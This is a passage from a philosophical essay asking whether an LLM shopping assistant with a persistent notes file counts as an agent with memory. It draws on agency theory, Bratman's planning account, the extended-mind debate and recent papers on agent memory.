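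Foster distinguishes memory from state, describing memory as "state interpreted as part of the agent's continuing identity", including its beliefs, commitments and goals. The number in the counter's file is only state, but the budget note looks more like memory because later decisions depend on it. Foster's description doesn't specify who does the interpreting, however. If the shopping assistant read the counter's file as the number of bicycles bought so far, the same digits would presumably become memory.

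The assistant is also a poor fit for autonomy, one of the four properties. Foster's autonomous systems decide when to act and don't only respond to requests, whereas the assistant does nothing until the user writes. But Foster also counts a system as an agent if it keeps context across conversations, chooses its actions as it goes in pursuit of a user's objectives, and adapts to feedback, and the assistant does all three. The two passages are compatible only if choosing the next tool call counts as enough autonomy, and Foster does allow that the autonomy is partial.

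### Goals of its own

Enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind that starts from living organisms, has much stricter requirements for agency. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does when it produces its membrane. A boundary that an observer draws for convenience isn't enough. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system, at least sometimes, adjusts its exchange with the environment. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air much like someone who falls off it, but only the diver initiated the movement. *Normativity* means that these adjustments can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates.

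Barandiaran and colleagues give examples that meet only two of the three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and their tremor comes from their own body, but the tremor serves no norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own need is met, but by the mother's activity rather than the kitten's. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. The definition requires only this kind of self-sustaining organisation, not life as such.

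In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and conclude that the models aren't agents. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself. Its goals come from training and prompts, and it isn't at risk if it does badly. They are more lenient on asymmetry. They compare a prompted model to something rolling downhill, but say that additions such as memory and planning let it "partially escape" by changing the landscape it rolls through. On their account, a read-write file therefore brings the assistant closer to meeting the asymmetry condition but doesn't make it an agent.

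They also compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he lost. To explain why notes wouldn't do the same for a model, they would have to say that Leonard already meets their theory's other conditions. He has a body to keep alive and purposes that matter to him, so the notes extend what an existing agent can do.

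A budget set by the user could still be a norm for the assistant, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow for social norms that an individual takes on from others. But they add that success or failure then has some effect on the individual. If the assistant overspends, the user loses money and the assistant loses nothing. An operator could program the harness to delete the notes after every overspend. The assistant would then lose something, but only because the operator had decided to treat overspending as a failure, whereas a bacterium that swims away from food starves without anyone having made a rule.

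The disagreement with the weaker definitions is over whether a system can be an agent if somebody else supplied its goals, and better notes in the file won't settle it. Franklin and Graesser say it can. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models easily count as agents on the view that minds are information processors, but they reject that view because it doesn't distinguish an action from a mere output.

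### Does a plan in a file commit the next session?

An agent in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense needs to make some decisions in advance, but it doesn't need to keep itself alive. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time and other resources, and intentions help people coordinate their own activities and coordinate with others.

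Such intentions are usually parts of incomplete plans. In the paper's example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he already plans to meet an old friend then, which leaves a taxi or the bus. He can choose between them without reconsidering whether to fly.

That only works if plans have some stability. For Bratman, resistance to reconsideration is "a defining feature of intention". Donald Davidson takes the opposing view that an intention is like an interim report, a judgement about what would be best given one's current beliefs. On this view, if the beliefs change, there is no general reason to stick to the intention. Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. It can be reasonable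 to go in anyway, even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert, because comparing again takes time and effort and may upset other arrangements.

Both of Bratman's reasons for planning apply to the shopping assistant, perhaps more than they do to people, because each session begins with an empty context window. Suppose that on Monday it compares forty bicycles and writes in its file: "Plan: buy the red one from shop A when the sale starts on Friday. Get lights to fit." On Wednesday the user asks about lights. The plan gives the assistant a specific problem to solve and rules out lights that won't fit the red bicycle. On Friday shop B offers a similar bicycle for five euros less. The assistant starts comparing again if it treats the note as Davidson's interim report, but buys the red bicycle if it treats the note as an intention.

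The file contains the same text whether the note is treated as a decision or as advice. Any leaning the model has towards the red bicycle on Friday comes from reading that text. A decision changes the person who makes it, so in that respect the note is closer to advice from a well-informed predecessor. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes plans that an agent has adopted from recipes that it merely knows about, and writing "Plan" at the top of a note doesn't turn a recipe into an adopted plan.

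But Bratman's account of why intentions are stable narrows the gap. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on background habits, which Bratman counts as reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. These habits are general and aren't part of a particular intention, such as the intention to fly on Sunday. A model could likewise acquire in training a general tendency, stored in its weights, to keep to the plans in its file unless something important has changed.

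An experimenter could test this by giving the assistant Monday's plan on Friday and varying how much cheaper shop B is, then repeating the trials with the same text labelled as a stranger's suggestion. The assistant would be treating its plan roughly as Bratman says people treat theirs if it ignored a saving of five euros, reconsidered at a hundred, dropped the plan if shop A had closed, and gave the stranger's version less weight. If the label made no difference, the plan would be functioning as advice.

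The commitment could also come from the harness. Bratman and colleagues designed an architecture for artificial agents with a filter that discards options incompatible with existing plans before any deliberation. A second mechanism overrides the filter when an option meets certain conditions, and the agent then reconsiders the existing plan. The filter has to take much less computation than the deliberation it avoids. A programmer could build this around the notes file, so that the harness hides other bicycles from the model unless they are at least 50 euros cheaper or shop A has sold out. The model would never see shop B's offer, so the system would keep to its plan even where the model would have switched if shown it. Bratman and colleagues explicitly include that situation in their taxonomy. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, take a related approach,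 specifying how committed an artificial agent is by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Neither proposal gives any reason why the plans couldn't be stored in a file.

The plan is still easier for someone else to tamper with than a person's intentions are. Others can persuade a person to change their intentions but can't edit them directly, whereas the plan could be edited overnight, as the budget was. Foster raises the general problem that these systems interpret outside content with the same machinery as instructions, so someone has to decide which observations may alter an agent's goals.

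*Rational Planning Agency* (2017) treats consistency, stability and the fitting of means to ends as norms of rationality, and examines whether a planning agent would endorse them on reflection. A person who abandons a good plan for no reason has let themselves down. If the assistant does this on Friday with a plan from Monday, the user has grounds for complaint, but the assistant has let itself down only if both sessions belong to the same agent.

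On balance, a plan in a file is advice by default, but it can work as an intention if the weights or the harness reliably keep the assistant from reconsidering it. The file is therefore necessary but not sufficient for planning across sessions. Without one, the assistant can still plan within a session, which may last for hours. An automatic log could replace the file, because the assistant can announce a new plan that supersedes the old one. A plan in the operator's handbook is an order, which the assistant may carry out without forming the intention itself.

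### The verdicts, and the thermostat

| Definition | Single call | Loop, no file | Loop, read-only record | Loop, read-write file | Counter script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Yes, during a session | Yes, during a session | Yes, and effects reach later sessions | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Unclear, even if the prompt reports the change | Not across sessions | If the record reflects the change | Yes, if the file counts as part of the policy | No |
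| Intentional stance | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools in a loop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foster | No | No | Only if the record accumulates | Yes | No |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bratman | No | Within a session | Across sessions only with a log of its own plans | Across sessions, if it reliably keeps to plans | No |

Critics often complain that the weaker definitions count thermostats as agents. If a thermostat qualifies, calling a shopping assistant an agent seems to tell us very little about it. Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats qualify, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes of any definition, and Wooldridge uses the thermostat as a first example of an agent.

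Franklin and Graesser intend the word "agent" to mark out a broad class. They call that class too large to be useful as it stands, and expect people to add further properties, such as learning or the ability to communicate. Wooldridge has a separate category of intelligent agents, which must balance pursuing a goal against responding to change, and this category excludes thermostats. Russell and Norvig, whom Franklin and Graesser quote, regard the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

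This is a fair defence, but if thermostats are agents, showing that the assistant is one doesn't show that it has goals in any richer sense, or that anyone should trust it to make purchases. The weak definitions also can't explain what a notes file contributes, since they count a thermostat with no state as an agent and exclude the counter script, which does have state.

Stricter definitions also have drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat, but for the same reason they generally exclude a trained game-playing program once its policy is frozen, however well it plays. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude the thermostat and every assistant in the table. Foster excludes the thermostat because its responses are fixed in advance, which seems the right reason, but also requires memory across interactions. An assistant that spent a whole day finding and buying a bicycle would therefore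 not be an agent if it kept no notes afterwards.

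## Is the file part of the agent or part of its surroundings?

Foster treats the notes file as the agent's memory, which assumes that the file is part of the agent. If it is, the agent has persistent state and carried the 400-euro limit from Monday to Tuesday. Tuesday's session can also be described with the agent as only the model and its harness, which start each session with an empty context window. The file is then part of the agent's surroundings, like the shop's order page, and the agent has no persistent state but acts on a world that does.

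The dependence test can't show whether the file is part of the agent or part of its surroundings, because it only shows that what happened on Monday affected what happened on Tuesday. The answer matters for how we describe tampering. Someone who changes 400 to 500 in the file overnight has altered the agent if the file is part of it, and only the agent's surroundings otherwise.

Engineers define the agent's boundary differently. Huang and colleagues call memory external if it sits outside the model's parameters and internal state, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory as persistent state outside the model. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the environment as an external module that the agent cannot "directly" modify. By that definition, a file the agent can read and write is part of the agent, and a read-only handbook is not. Without the word "directly",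 the shop's order page would also be part of the agent, since the assistant modifies it by ordering a helmet.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) also classifies a store by who can change it. It counts Wikipedia as part of the environment because other people may change it unexpectedly, but counts an offline copy that only the agent can write to as internal memory. By that standard, the budget file is part of the agent only while nobody else can edit it. The paper adds that developers may choose whichever framing is consistent and useful for their work. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) argue that a visible trail can substitute for an agent's internal memory while remaining in the environment, so a file outside the agent could still serve as memory.

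### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Philosophers have argued over a similar boundary in people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Selecting a button and turning a shape with it takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of their thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, which Clark later named the parity principle, is that any part of the world that does something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is part of the cognitive process.

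Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga.

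Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had a belief about the street before he looked it up in his notebook. The alternative is that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. They call this "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. Otto uses his notebook as routinely as Inga uses her memory, so mentioning it in every explanation adds nothing.

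They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and on their view he believed all along that the museum was there. The dependence test with limits of 400 and 500 euros has the same structure. By the same reasoning, the two assistants have different beliefs about the limit before either opens its file.

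Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's:

- **Constant use:** when the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access:** the information is directly available without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without further checking.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some time, and it is there because he did.

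### The budget file on Monday and Tuesday

The assistant meets the criterion of constant use because it consulted its files at the start of both sessions. But it was following the harness's instructions, so it meets the criterion only as reliably as the model follows them. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark says that Otto won't answer "I don't know" until he has checked his notebook, whereas a model with a file tool can give that answer without checking its files.

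Khan and Lipizzi (2026) tested how agents use such a store in *Memory in the Loop*. In a six-turn conversation about a trip, the user stated five lasting constraints early on and later asked for all of them. The agents could see only the last four messages. Without a way to save the constraints, they recalled none of the five in any run. With tools for saving and recalling facts, four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family each recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five on average.

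The store never lost a fact, but the agents read it only once per run, through a search that returned at most eight items. Each agent saved up to 17 items, often the same constraint in new words. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the store was fully available but only weakly connected to the agent, and they don't claim it as part of the agent's working memory. Their instructions contributed to the single reading, because they told the agents to recall facts when the user asked for earlier information, not before every answer. This supports their broader point that constant use depends on how developers build the agent's loop. A harness can check the store in code before every action, or load the notes at the start of each session, as Claude Code does.

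Easy access is less of a problem. Reaching the budget took two calls, one to list the files and one to read the file, which is not obviously harder than finding a page in a notebook. Khan and Lipizzi interpret this condition as a limit on speed, arguing that a store can serve as working memory only if reading it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. A model call takes about a second. Reading a store inside the same program takes about 100 microseconds, and reading a distant database takes about 110 milliseconds. They accept that Otto's notebook is too slow by this standard and classify it as extended *long-term* memory.

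Clark and Chalmers require less. They describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve that information. They would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results. A one-line budget file easily meets this standard, but thousands of notes might not if the search sometimes misses the right one.

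On Tuesday the model took the line in the file at face value, as automatic endorsement requires. But the model may treat the shop's listed price the same way, and this hardly makes the shop part of the agent. Developers also have reason to discourage automatic endorsement, because of the malicious notes that Anthropic warns about. A model that checks its notes against other evidence is safer, but by this condition its file is less a part of it. Clark likewise accepts that if someone starts tampering with Otto's notebook and Otto becomes wary of it, the notebook stops being part of his mind.

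It is unclear whether the file meets the condition of past endorsement, because the endorsement must be conscious and nobody has established whether language models are conscious of anything. If it's enough that the system accepted the information and wrote it down for that reason, Monday's note meets the condition, but a line that someone edited overnight does not, even if the model uses, reaches and trusts it exactly as before. Clark and Chalmers mention tampering with Otto's notebook as a puzzle and give no general answer. They also doubt whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

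Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out a problem with dropping the past-endorsement condition. Anyone with a phone can easily reach directory assistance, uses it when they need a number, and believes what the operator says. Without the condition, they would already believe the correct number of every listed person, which Rupert calls absurd. By the same reasoning, a shopping assistant with a reliable price search would believe every price in the shop before looking any up. Keeping the condition avoids this, but then what gets into the extended mind depends on an act of acceptance inside the head, which makes the notebook look more like a tool that the mind uses. For the assistant, the acceptance took place in Monday's context window, which no longer exists.

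### The pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. By Clark's reasoning, they say, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they aren't parts of muscles. Likewise, even if the assistant always reads its file, trusts it and depends on it, that doesn't make the file part of the assistant.

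In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher reply that this misstates the argument. The argument is that X and Y together make up some third thing, Z, not that X is part of Y because the two are coupled. In a steam engine's governor, for example, spinning weights control a throttle valve. Both are part of the governor, though the weights aren't part of the valve. Applied to the assistant, the claim is that the model, the harness and the file together make up an agent, which doesn't require the file to be part of the *model*.

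Clark makes a related reply to the pencil joke, arguing that a notebook's inability to think on its own is no objection because a single nerve cell can't think on its own either. *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), a blog post about the dispute, quotes his complaint that calling one part of a system "cognitive" seems "almost unintelligible".

That answers the charge of a fallacy, but Adams and Maher admit that a problem remains. A bungee jumper and the cord are tightly coupled, and one can't explain how either moves without referring to the other, yet none of the jumper's thinking spreads into the cord. So something besides tight coupling has to distinguish Otto and his notebook from the jumper and the cord.

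Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal processes that involve *non-derived content*. Written words have derived content because they get their meaning from convention, whereas brain states have meaning without it. Otto's notebook contains only derived content, so on their view no cognition happens in it.

Clark objects that someone solving a problem might picture two overlapping circles that stand for sets. The overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet the picture is part of the person's thinking. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later, and thinks we would readily count those images as part of their minds. Adams and Aizawa answer that circles on paper get their meaning from convention, but a mental image of them may get its meaning some other way. They add that they never required every part of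 a cognitive process to have non-derived content, only some part. Clark thinks this concession is enough, because if some parts can have derived content, the notebook can be one of them. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), he attributes much of the dispute to "crossed wires".

The words "400 euros at most" have derived content both in the file and in the context window after the harness copies them there, so Adams and Aizawa's criterion gives no reason to draw a line between the two. It might separate text from what the weights do with text. If what the weights do also lacks non-derived content, then by that criterion the assistant has no mind for the file to be part of. The file could still be part of the *agent* in a weaker sense, just as a hard disk is part of a computer whether or not computers think.

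### Notebooks that never mix up a list

Rupert distinguishes the *embedded* view, that thinking relies heavily on outside objects but the thinker ends at the skin, from the *extended* view, that some of those objects are parts of the thinker. Because the embedded view is more conservative, Rupert would keep it unless the extended view explained more. Rupert argues from experiments on human memory that it does not.

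In one kind of experiment, people memorise pairs of names, such as married couples. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, and reads out the new couples. People learn the second list more slowly than they would a list of new names, because the old pairings interfere. But someone who writes both lists in a notebook gets every pair right at the first attempt by reading the second list.

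People also remember a pair of words better if they make up a sentence to connect them, such as "The cow chased the ball", than if they read someone else's sentence. A notebook preserves the words equally well whoever made up the sentence. Psychologists of memory study patterns like these, and Rupert concludes that a category broad enough to include both brains and notebooks would explain very little.

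Clark replies to a similar complaint from Adams and Aizawa that what matters is whether the information is typically trusted and guides choices, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. He says he never claimed that the two kinds of storage work alike. An alien whose memories never faded or interfered with each other would still have beliefs. This is a good answer to the claim that only human-like memory counts, but a weaker one to Rupert, who asks what researchers gain from the broader category.

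It would be odd to hold a language model's file to the standard of human memory. But Khan and Lipizzi found something that superficially resembles interference in human memory. Repeated copies of some constraints took up two to five of the eight places in each search result, and in many runs they pushed another constraint out. When Khan and Lipizzi added a filter that silently refused near-duplicates, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0 out of five. Rupert could fairly reply that this only confirms the difference between the file and human memory, since a few lines of code fixed the problem.

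### Looking something up

The philosopher Keith Butler, whom Clark quotes in *Memento's Revenge*, wrote that "Otto has to look at his notebook while Inga has to look at ...". If consulting a notebook is perception, the notebook is part of the world Otto perceives, not part of Otto.

Clark replies that this argument assumes its own conclusion. If Otto and the notebook form a single system, information passing between them stays inside the system, and reading is closer to introspection. Clark and Chalmers had already given the example of the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which recalls information by having it displayed across its field of vision, and we would still call that memory.

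Clark also considers some attempts to find an independent mark of perception, which would distinguish Otto's reading from Inga's remembering. Martin Davies suggested that Otto can misread his notebook, but Inga can also make mistakes when retrieving a memory. Davies also noted that other people can read the notebook. Clark replies that Inga's memories would still be hers if science found a way for others to access them.

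Kim Sterelny's more serious objection is that other people can deceive us through what we perceive, so we have evolved and learned ways to guard against it, whereas the parts of a brain have no reason to deceive one another. Clark answers that we often don't guard against deception. Stage magicians succeed because we rely on the scene in front of us to stay as it was, almost as if it were our own memory. He proposes that the less someone checks a source, the more it works like an internal one.

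The distinction between looking and remembering is hard to apply to the assistant. The model receives the budget file the same way it receives the shop's web page, as the result of a tool call. If that makes reading the file perception, then everything the model receives is perception, including its own words from a minute earlier. Sources can still differ on Clark's test, because a developer can train or instruct a model to trust its notes more than web pages. But the notes may contain text from a web page, so Sterelny's worry about deception applies to them too.

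### A notebook without an Otto

Otto's brain still works without the notebook, and he knows that he has one, what it is for and how to read it. The argument starts with this person, and the question is whether the notebook does the job of one of his parts. The assistant has no such starting point, because everything it has about Monday arrives as text, whether from a file, a log or a user who types it again. So we have to decide what counts as the model's head before we can ask what we would say if the same process happened "in the head".

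If the head corresponds to the weights, nothing in it is comparable to the file, because the model never stores a user's budget there. If it corresponds to the context window, the comparison works well. If Monday's session had continued into Tuesday, the user's sentence about 400 euros would still have been in the window and would have led to the same refusal as the line from the file. But the window lasts only as long as the session, so the inner part of the agent would have no persistent state of its own. If the head corresponds to the whole system, the file is inside by definition and the argument is unnecessary.

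This weakens both sides' arguments. Someone who wants to exclude the file can't appeal to skin or skull, or to the long-standing habit of treating people as ending there, which is part of what makes Rupert's conservative view attractive. Clark and Chalmers lose an argument too. They say that anyone who leaves the notebook out of Otto should, to be consistent, also leave out Inga's unconscious memories, which would reduce the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states", meaning whatever is going on in it at that moment. That is hard to accept about a person, but it's close to what crowecawcaw thinks is true of a language model, that there is only a fixed function and the text it is currently processing.

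### The Library Theorem

Mainen (2026) argues in *The Library Theorem* that an indexed file system plays the role that a larger context window would, so a model with such a file system is "a different cognitive system" rather than a model with a tool.

The theorem concerns how many reads a model needs to find an item in a store. It treats the context window as a page, so the model can read one page of the store at each step. If the store has N pages in no particular order, finding one item takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average. With an index whose pages each point to b others, it takes at most log_b N reads, rounded up, plus one for the page itself. For 1,000 pages and b = 100, that is about 500 reads without the index and at most three with it. If the model adds a page at every step and searches each time, the total number of reads over T steps grows roughly as T² without an index and as T log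 T with one.

Mainen tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, look up random four-letter strings in a store with ten entries per page. With the entries in random order, the model read a median of 3 pages when there were 50 entries and 21 when there were 500. With an index, the median was 1 at every size. At 2,000 entries, a typical search used about 914,000 tokens without the index and 6,000 with it. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy at 500 entries fell to 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent with no index, so the model was relying on the index. The newer GPT-5.4 needed 5 reads to search sorted pages without an index, compared with 21 for GPT-4o-mini, but with an index it also needed only 1.

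The result was different when Mainen filled the store with one-sentence encyclopedia facts about English words, which the model had almost certainly met in training, and gave it a two-level index. Accuracy was 90 per cent with 100 entries but 27 per cent with 200. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 entries, the model used up its limit of 100,000 tokens, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts and instead generated plausible answers from its training. The same index gave perfect accuracy on a list of plain integers.

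The failure seems to require both familiar content and a longer route to the answer. Mainen attributes it to familiar content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 100 per cent on the same 200 encyclopedia entries with a simple one-level index. The GPT-5.4 results cover only the random strings, so newer models may not fail in this way.

The theorem doesn't settle whether the store is part of the agent. A person in a library gains just as much from a catalogue, and Adams and Aizawa would say that Mainen has measured only how useful the coupling is. Khan and Lipizzi concede that their own measurements support a claim about parts only if memory is already defined by its function.

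The encyclopedia result is more relevant to the question. Mainen concludes that a store extends the system only if it is authoritative, meaning that the model consults it even when it could answer without it. The model has to consult its file for the budget, because training could not have taught it what this user can spend. But the address in Otto's example, that of the Museum of Modern Art, appears in many documents, so a model with "53rd Street" in its notes might answer correctly without opening them. A model with Twin Otto's notes might likewise ignore "51st Street", and that entry would then have no effect on what the model did.

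If a harness loads the notes at the start of every session, the model always sees them, though it could still disregard them. If the model also relies on the notes and nobody else can change them, there is little reason to call the file part of the surroundings. The bicycle assistant comes close to meeting these conditions on Tuesday, but only because it followed the instruction to look at the file and nobody opened the file overnight.

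## Are written notes memory if the model never learns from them?

Even if the budget file is part of the shopping assistant, one could still deny that it is a memory, because the model that reads it on Tuesday is identical to the model that wrote it on Monday. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) take this position in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They accept notes as engineering, since people can inspect, correct and delete them, but they call it a category error, "treating a memo as a mind", to describe a growing pile of notes as learning.

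### Changing the text or changing the weights

Xu and colleagues divide whatever determines a model's output into θ and C. θ is the weights and anything else that lastingly changes how the model processes its input, and C is the text in the context window. Experience can affect later behaviour through either. Monday's conversation changed C on Tuesday through the file, whereas training the model on that conversation overnight would have changed θ.

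They compare the two to keeping a diary and learning a lesson. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if a new situation resembles the old one enough to make them open it, while someone who has absorbed the lesson doesn't need to look it up. Suppose the assistant orders a helmet in the wrong size and writes "check helmet sizes" in its file. The note may not help when the user asks for gloves a month later, but a person who had learned to check sizes would probably check the gloves too.

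With θ_t for the weights after t sessions, any system that only writes notes satisfies

θ_t = θ_0

however many sessions it has had. The system as a whole may get much better at its job. What stays the same is how well the model does when nobody hands it the notes. Xu and colleagues call this the "frozen novice" problem.

People accept the equation but dispute the claim that expertise depends on the part that stays fixed. Xu and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, which found that beginners in physics group problems by what they look like ("inclined plane problems"), while experts group them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy. On Xu and colleagues' reading, the experts have reorganised what they know, and a longer notes file doesn't reorganise anything in the model.

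Xu and colleagues also appeal to complementary learning systems, a theory of the brain from the 1990s. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes, and the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge from them, partly during sleep. By analogy, an agent with a notes file would have the fast half without the slow half. Letta has proposed that agents tidy their notes between sessions, but Xu and colleagues don't count this as the slow half, because it rewrites text without changing the model's weights.

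The comparison with the brain supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The hippocampus is a memory system too, so if the file does the job of the hippocampus, the file is one kind of memory and the assistant lacks another kind. The paper's own classification lists external stores as "episodic" memory.

### A theorem about new combinations

None of this yet shows that relying on notes makes a system perform worse. To support that claim, Xu and colleagues offer a theorem about how many examples a system needs before it can handle new combinations of familiar things.

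A manufacturer might make 20 bicycle parts to its own unpublished standard, and a user might ask the assistant whether two of them fit together. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, and the assistant's file records the right answer for some of them. The assistant answers those correctly by looking them up, but for any other pair the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. The theorem assumes that the model's accuracy on these new pairs never exceeds some ceiling below 100 per cent, however it reasons about the examples.

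Let N be the number of pairs, n the number on file, a the ceiling, and T the accuracy the user wants across all pairs. The pairs on file contribute n correct answers and the others at most (N − n)a, so reaching the target requires

n + (N − n)a ≥ TN

which rearranges to

n ≥ N(T − a)/(1 − a)

With a ceiling of 60 per cent and a target of 90, the fraction of pairs the file has to hold is 0.3/0.4, or three quarters. Three quarters of 190 is 142.5, so the file has to hold at least 143 pairs. The assistant then gets those 143 right and about 28 of the other 47, which makes 171, or 90 per cent of 190. With 40 parts there are 780 pairs and the file has to hold 585 of them, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of notes.

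The bound depends on the ceiling. At a ceiling of 80 per cent, 95 pairs are enough, and at 85 per cent, 64 are. At 90 per cent the bound falls to zero, because the model already reaches the target on pairs it has never seen, and Xu and colleagues then draw no conclusion about notes. One good note could be enough to raise the ceiling to 90 per cent. If the assistant works out from a few examples that two parts fit whenever their thread codes match, and writes down that rule, it may need no other entries. Xu and colleagues accept that rules in text "can generalize perfectly while resident in context".

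The theorem compares this with a system that trains on the examples instead of storing them. The number of examples that such a learner needs grows in proportion to

[d log(1/δ) + log(1/β)]/δ

where δ is the error rate the user will tolerate (10 per cent here) and β is the chance that training misses that target. The quantity d measures the variety of rules the learner has to choose between. Technically, it is the largest number of examples for which some rule in the family fits every possible pattern of answers.

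The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it gives no exact figure to compare with 143. If we take the constant as 1 and β as 5 per cent, a very simple family with d = 1 needs about 53 examples, but one with d = 20 needs about 490, which is more than the total number of pairs. With 20 parts, the theorem shows an advantage for training only if the rule is simple. With 100 parts and d = 100, training needs about 2,300 examples and notes need 3,713, and the gap widens as the number of parts grows.

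Xu and colleagues construct an extreme case from arithmetic, in which the rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the numbers 12 and 9 give 14. The constant must then be 7, because 108 + 7 = 115, which leaves 14. A single example determines the answer for every other pair, so training needs very few examples, while the notes system needs a number that grows with the square of the number of concepts. That contrast assumes frozen models are bad at this arithmetic. Current models can do it, and a harness that runs code makes it trivial, so the assistant could write "the constant is 7" in its file and answer everything from that note.

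The theorem also assumes an ideal learner that already knows what family the rule belongs to. It doesn't establish whether training a language model's weights comes close to that. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment on one of the most capable models available that gives notes and training the same computing budget. They say a frozen system with notes would refute their claim about performance in a given field if it consistently matched a trained one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. They also outline a test in which an agent would meet concepts one at a time over many sessions and then face questions that combine them, and the experimenter would score it both with and without its notes.

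### The case for written records

A model can infer a rule from examples in its context window, including examples read from its notes, and apply it to a new case. Two 2023 studies that Xu and colleagues cite showed that in simplified transformers this amounts to the same kind of adjustment that training makes. Xu and colleagues respond that the adjustment is lost when the examples leave the context window. That is true, but a file can supply the examples again in every session.

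*Externalization in LLM Agents* defends written records more generally, using the psychologist Donald Norman's idea of cognitive artifacts. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on the list, without enlarging the shopper's memory. The budget file does the same for the assistant, which on Tuesday only had to work out that 450 is more than 400. The review describes spoken language, writing, printing and computers as earlier steps in the same process, in which people moved mental work outside the head and used the freed capacity for other things. It also reports that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability came from changes around the model rather than to the model itself.

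Much human expertise works this way too. A doctor who sees a patient once a year relies on the chart for last year's blood pressure. Xu and colleagues could reply that the chart is only a memo, whereas medical school changed the doctor's brain. But training likewise changed the model, giving it the ability to read a note and act on it, though the model learns nothing further once it is in use.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts this but thinks it may not matter much. In "Write Things Down", from September 2026, he describes the plain-text Markdown files where Claude Code keeps notes as memory "in very crude form" and as a way to simulate continuous learning, which he distinguishes from the real thing. But he argues that writing made human learning "extendable and scalable", while speech is more like a context window, useful but quickly lost.

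The analogy is imperfect because people also learn from what they read. A student who has worked through a textbook can put it away, but a model still needs a note after reading it a thousand times. Thompson gives an example of what a model misses without learning. In August 2026 he was planning a home server with Claude, whose training data ended in January. Claude badly misjudged the price of memory chips and kept advising him to wait for prices to fall. A list of current prices in a file would presumably have fixed the first mistake. The second came from a general expectation about how prices behave, which may be harder to correct with a note.

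### Can anyone learn the saxophone from notes?

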